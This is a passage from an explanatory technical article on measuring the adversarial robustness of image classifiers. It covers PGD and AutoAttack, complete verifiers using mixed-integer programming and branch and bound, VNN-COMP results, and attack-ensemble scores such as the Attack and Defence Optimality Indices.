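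Wang used the retest as the baseline for a new defence, which replaces a network's last layer with a rule that compares the image's internal features with a typical example of each class. These examples depend partly on the original classifier's predictions for the other images in the batch. The defence raised the Bartoldson network's measured accuracy to 76.4%, above the RobustBench leader's 75.28%.

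Wang acknowledges that ordinary gradient attacks would overstate the new rule's robustness, because the rule can jump abruptly when a prediction changes. Wang therefore attacks the original classifier and a smoothed copy of the new one, tests the resulting images on the real system, and adds Square Attack. The comparison is uneven because the original network is attacked directly, while the gradient attack reaches the new one only by transfer, which usually finds fewer errors. Some of the 2.3-point improvement could therefore come from the test, as DUCAT's apparent gain under AutoAttack did before DAWA.

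## How close do the best attacks come to the true worst case?

An attack gives an upper bound on a network's robust accuracy and a proof gives a lower bound, so the true value lies between them. For some small networks the two bounds meet, so a tester can tell exactly how many errors PGD missed.

### Proving that no error exists

For a linear model, a failed MultiTargeted search proves that the image is robust. For a deep network, the proof requires a separate program called a verifier. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) distinguishes two kinds. An incomplete verifier works with a set that contains every output the network can produce from S(x) and usually others. If this set includes an error, the verifier can't determine whether the network could produce it. A complete verifier works with the exact set and, given enough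 time, either proves that the image is robust or finds an adversarial example. With a time limit, it leaves some images undecided.

The difficulty comes mainly from the network's ReLUs, units that output max(0, v) for an input v. Suppose that v stays between lo and hi for every image in S(x). If lo is at least 0, the ReLU is always on and simply outputs v. If hi is at most 0, it is always off and outputs 0. Otherwise it is unstable, and the verifier has to consider both cases. Tjeng and colleagues describe the output h of an unstable ReLU with a switch s that must be 0 or 1:

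h ≥ 0, h ≥ v, h ≤ hi · s, h ≤ v − lo · (1 − s)

These conditions force h to be 0 when s = 0 and to equal v when s = 1. The rest of the network is linear, so the whole question becomes a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The solver searches for a point in S(x) where a wrong class scores higher than the true one.

A made-up network with one adjustable pixel shows how the solver works. The attacker can change the pixel by any amount u between −1 and 1, and the network has two ReLUs:

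- h_1 = max(0, u)
- h_2 = max(0, u + 0.5)
- margin loss = h_1 − h_2 − 0.1

The true maximum of the margin loss is −0.1, so the image is robust. The crudest check treats the two ReLUs as independent. Since h_1 is at most 1 and h_2 is at least 0, this check only shows that the margin loss is at most 0.9. A better check lets the switches take fractional values. Its worst case is u = −0.5 with the first switch at 0.25, which allows h_1 = 0.25 and a margin loss of 0.15. This bound is still positive, so it doesn't prove that the image is robust. The real network's margin loss at u = −0.5 is −0.1, so the solver hasn't found an error either.

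The solver now splits the problem in two. If the first ReLU is off, h_1 is 0 and the margin loss is at most −0.1. If it is on, u is at least 0, h_2 equals u + 0.5, and the margin loss is −0.6. Both values are negative, which proves the image is robust. In this procedure, called branch and bound, the solver computes a bound for each branch, discards the branch if the bound rules out an error, and otherwise splits it again.

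Tjeng and colleagues reduce the number of splits by finding tight values of lo and hi. They start with fast interval arithmetic and use slower linear programming only for ReLUs that might still be unstable. They also drop any wrong class that provably can't get the highest score. On one MNIST network, this method took 3.52 seconds per image, compared with 58 seconds when they computed the ranges for all possible images instead of only those in S(x).

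Today's leading verifiers also use branch and bound, but they compute the bounds faster. α,β-CROWN replaces each unstable ReLU with straight lines above and below it and passes these through the layers on a graphics processor. It adjusts the slope α of each lower line by gradient steps, much as PGD adjusts an image, to improve the bound. In the example above, α = 0 for the second ReLU gives a bound of 0.9, while α = 0.5 gives 0.15, the same as the linear program. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so poorly chosen slopes leave more images undecided but never lead to a false proof.

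### What PGD missed

Tjeng and colleagues determined whether a successful attack exists for each of the 10,000 MNIST test images, using two small network designs. This took about ten hours on eight processors for each network. The table gives accuracies in per cent under an ℓ∞ budget. The last column gives the share of successful attacks that PGD missed, counting only images that the network classifies correctly before the attack.

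| Network | Budget | Clean | Under PGD | Exact | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.1 | 98.11 | 95.89 | 95.62 | 11% |
| Fully connected | 0.1 | 95.98 | 90.97 | 90.26 | 12% |
| Convolutional | 0.2 | 95.77 | 90.46 | 89.32 | 18% |
| Convolutional | 0.3 | 88.60 | 77.30 | 74.21 | 21% |
| Convolutional | 0.4 | 73.87 | 60.78 | 51.02 | 43% |

The four convolutional networks have the same design, but each was trained for its own perturbation budget. PGD overstated robust accuracy by about a quarter of a percentage point at a budget of 0.1 and by almost ten points at 0.4, where it missed more than two in five of the vulnerable images.

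Most of the errors that PGD missed were only just within the budget. Tjeng and colleagues measured the smallest change that causes an error for each image, then ran PGD from one random start. PGD nearly always succeeded when this smallest change was far below the budget, but its success rate fell sharply as the change approached the budget. They suggest that errors farther from the image take up less of S(x), so fewer starting points lead to them. A network could therefore look robust under PGD if training had pushed most of its errors to just inside the budget.

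These figures probably overstate how much a good attack would miss today, because the experiment predates Auto-PGD and AutoAttack. The convolutional networks are also unusual because their training minimised a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss, which makes a network easier to verify.

### What recent verifiers leave undecided

Researchers compare verifiers each year in a competition called VNN-COMP. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and eleven submitted tools in 2026. α,β-CROWN won in 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) write in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best tools again combined branch and bound with linear bounds on a graphics processor.

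One set of tasks in the 2026 competition came from six networks trained to be provably robust. Before the competition, its proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier left 2,994 of the 60,000 images undecided. Adding the undecided images to the proven ones gives the highest value that robust accuracy could have:

| Data and budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Proven robust | Undecided | Range for robust accuracy |
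|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81–30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35–32.36% |

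At 8/255 the range spans less than a point and a half. At 2/255 it is much larger, and the ranges for the two networks overlap, so we can't tell which is more robust. The wide network has the lower proven accuracy, but that may only mean it is harder to verify.

The competition used 60 images from these networks, deliberately including many hard ones. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of them (63.3%), proving 27 robust and finding errors on 11. It had less time here, an average of six minutes per image, because each set of tasks had a six-hour limit. In a set of 200 CIFAR-100 tasks, it proved 127 images robust and found errors on 33, leaving 20% undecided. The α,β-CROWN team had proposed these tasks and left out the images that a basic verifier could prove robust, so the undecided share of an ordinary test set would be smaller.

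A tool called SuperSimple didn't prove any image robust in either set, but it found 11 errors in the first and 33 in the second, the same numbers as α,β-CROWN. This may mean that most of the undecided images are robust but unproven, or that all the tools miss the same hard errors.

Verifiers can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect or unsupported results from NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN. The SoundnessBench tasks include errors designed to be hard for PGD to find, so that a verifier with a bug may report a false proof. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but the network runs in floating point. Because of rounding, a result very close to the decision boundary can change with the software that runs the network.

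### Why the largest networks are out of reach

Each unstable ReLU can double the number of on-off patterns the solver has to consider. One of Tjeng and colleagues' MNIST networks has only 500 ReLUs, but about 298 of them were unstable for a typical image, which allows up to 2^298 patterns. Good bounds let the solver rule out most of these without checking each one, but it still ran out of time on 16% of the images, which left robust accuracy somewhere between 69.19% and 85.64%.

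The total number of ReLUs matters less. On a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs, the solver ran out of time on only 0.31% of images. About 1,900 of those ReLUs were unstable, more than in the small network, but the solver could rule out almost seven of the nine wrong classes before branching, compared with none in the small network.

Training therefore affects how hard a network is to verify. Of two MNIST networks with the same design and 4,804 ReLUs each, the one trained with provable bounds took 3.52 seconds per image to verify and averaged 121 unstable ReLUs, while the one trained against PGD took 135.74 seconds and averaged 546. Setting small weights to zero can also make verification easier. When Tjeng and colleagues removed 80% of the first layer's weights and 25% of the second layer's from the 500-ReLU network, the undecided share dropped from 16% to 3% and clean accuracy fell by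 only 0.04 points.

Networks that are easy to verify tend to be less accurate. The CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs classifies only 27% of unaltered images correctly, and the best proven accuracy at 8/255 in the table above is 35.49%. The RobustBench leader is far more accurate on unaltered images and under AutoAttack, but has no comparable proof.

Fast incomplete verification methods give weak bounds on ordinary networks. On small MNIST networks without robust training, Tjeng and colleagues found that the largest budget these methods could certify was less than half the true distance to the nearest error. In deeper networks, the uncertainty in each layer's range carries over to the next. Transformers are even harder to verify because they contain several kinds of non-linear operation besides ReLUs. The vision transformers in VNN-COMP have two or three layers and three attention heads,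 and the budget is only 1/255.

### The best result from a pool of attacks

When the true worst case has not been proved, a tester can compare an attack with the best result that many attacks achieve together. *AttackBench* (2024) introduced a score for this comparison, and *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) extended it from single attacks to ensembles.

Both use minimum-norm attacks, which, like FAB, look for the smallest change that causes an error. If attack a finds an error at distance d_a(x) from image x, the robust accuracy it measures at any budget ε is the share of images with d_a(x) > ε. A single run therefore covers every budget, and plotting this share against ε gives the robustness curve.

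The attack frontier is the curve that results from keeping, for each image, the smallest distance that any attack in the pool found. Let ε_0 be the smallest budget at which the frontier reaches zero accuracy, and let "area" mean the area under a curve from 0 to ε_0. The Attack Optimality Index is then

AOI of attack a = (clean accuracy · ε_0 − area for a) / (clean accuracy · ε_0 − area for the frontier)

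An attack that finds the smallest distance on every image scores 1, or 100%. An attack that finds nothing scores 0.

Suppose a pool contains two attacks, A and B, and the test set has four images that the network classifies correctly. The distances below are invented and in units of 1/255.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Area | AOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 2 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 6.50 | 87.5% |
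| Attack B | 3 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 6.25 | 93.8% |
| Frontier | 2 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 6.00 | 100% |

Here ε_0 is 10, and the area is the average distance, with distances above 10 counted as 10. For attack B, the index is (10 − 6.25)/(10 − 6), or 93.8%.

Now suppose someone adds an attack C, which finds an error on image 4 at a distance of 5. The frontier's area falls to 4.75 and ε_0 falls to 8. Attack B's index drops to 69.2% and attack A's to 61.5%, although neither attack has changed. The index doesn't account for errors that every attack in the pool misses, so an attack can score near 100% and still be far from the true worst case.

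### The 2026 comparison with AutoAttack

Scionis and colleagues tested 30 robust networks, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, on 1,000 images each. They designed their ensembles on 17 of the networks and held out the other 13 for the final test. They measured computation in queries, counting each forward or backward pass through the network as one.

The pool contained seven basic attacks, with extra versions that used random restarts or targeted one of the nine most likely wrong classes. One of the seven was a new version of Auto-PGD that reduces the budget after each success and increases it after each failure. For each norm, they built the ensemble as follows:

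1. Start with no attacks.
2. Consider giving each attack more queries, in multiples of 100 and up to 1,000 per run.
3. Make the change that raises the average AOI most per added query.
4. Repeat until the total reaches 4,000 queries, then continue to 8,000 and 12,000.

AutoAttack tests only one budget at a time, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets per network and joined the results with straight lines. The table covers the 13 held-out networks. The AutoAttack averages are calculated from the published scores for each network. The last two columns count the networks on which the 12,000-query ensemble did at least as well as AutoAttack.

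| Norm | AutoAttack, mean AOI | Ensemble, 4,000 queries | Ensemble, 12,000 queries | As good on AOI | As good at the standard budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.83% | 97.83% | 98.94% | 13 | 10 |
| ℓ2 | 97.14% | 98.83% | 99.56% | 12 | 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 99.23% | 99.29% | 99.57% | 10 | 5 |

Under ℓ2 at the standard budgets, the ensembles lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack did. The largest difference was on an ImageNet network whose accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the 12,000-query ensemble.

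Under ℓ∞, AutoAttack was close to the frontier, scoring between 98.29% and 99.87% across all 30 networks. The ensemble's average lead on the held-out networks was only about a third of a point, and some of that could come from joining AutoAttack's ten results with straight lines. At the standard budget, AutoAttack left accuracy 0.2 points lower on average than the ensemble did, and it used at most 6,691 queries per image. It therefore remains the better choice for an ordinary ℓ∞ test at one budget.

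How the ensemble divides its queries may explain this. Of the 12,000 queries under ℓ∞, 8,700 went to random restarts and only 100 to targeted runs, whereas AutoAttack relies heavily on targeted runs. Scionis and colleagues chose the ensemble for its average performance over all budgets, and a different attack may be best at any one budget.

The pool also lacks attacks that work without gradients, so Scionis and colleagues warn that it can't reliably test networks whose gradients are misleading. On such networks, all the attacks could miss the same errors and still score close to 100%. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, for such cases.

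### When robustness curves cross

A network that is more robust than another at one budget may be less robust at a larger one. Scionis and colleagues therefore also score networks by their whole curve. For each image, they take the largest distance that any network in the comparison achieves. These distances form a "defence frontier". A network's Defence Optimality Index (DOI) is the area under its curve divided by the area under this frontier.

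The next table compares pairs of networks, most of them named after the first author of the defence. Robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack at the standard budget.

| Data and norm | Network | Robust accuracy | DOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | Cui | 67.8% | 83.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | Gowal | 66.5% | 87.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | Wang, trained for ℓ∞ | 71.1% | 59.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | Maini, trained for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 58.9% | 60.4% |
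| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | Rodriguez-Munoz | 53.9% | 75.0% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | Chen | 45.2% | 74.1% |

The Wang network is 12 points ahead of the Maini network at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, but it falls behind at larger budgets and has a slightly lower index. The Chen network also overtakes the Rodriguez-Munoz network at larger budgets, but not by enough to give it the higher index.

Across the budgets that Scionis and colleagues tried, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places in the ℓ2 ranking, and all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two places under ℓ∞. Some of this movement matters little, because at very large budgets only a few of the 1,000 images survive on any network, and a handful of images can change the order.

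The DOI avoids choosing one budget, but it gives equal weight to all budgets up to the one at which the last image on the defence frontier fails. That budget may be well above the standard one. A network can therefore gain credit for resisting changes large enough to make the true label unclear. A tester who cares about a particular range of budgets should look at the curves themselves.

Scionis and colleagues also suggest a way to save computation when comparing a new network with an established one. If the new network's measured curve after 4,000 queries is already below the established network's curve after 12,000, they reject the new network without further tests, because more queries can only lower its curve. This settles which network has the lower measured curve but not which is more robust, since both curves are upper bounds and the attacks may have missed errors in the established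 network. To prove that the established network is more robust at some budget, a tester would need a verifier's lower bound on its accuracy that is higher than the new network's measured accuracy.
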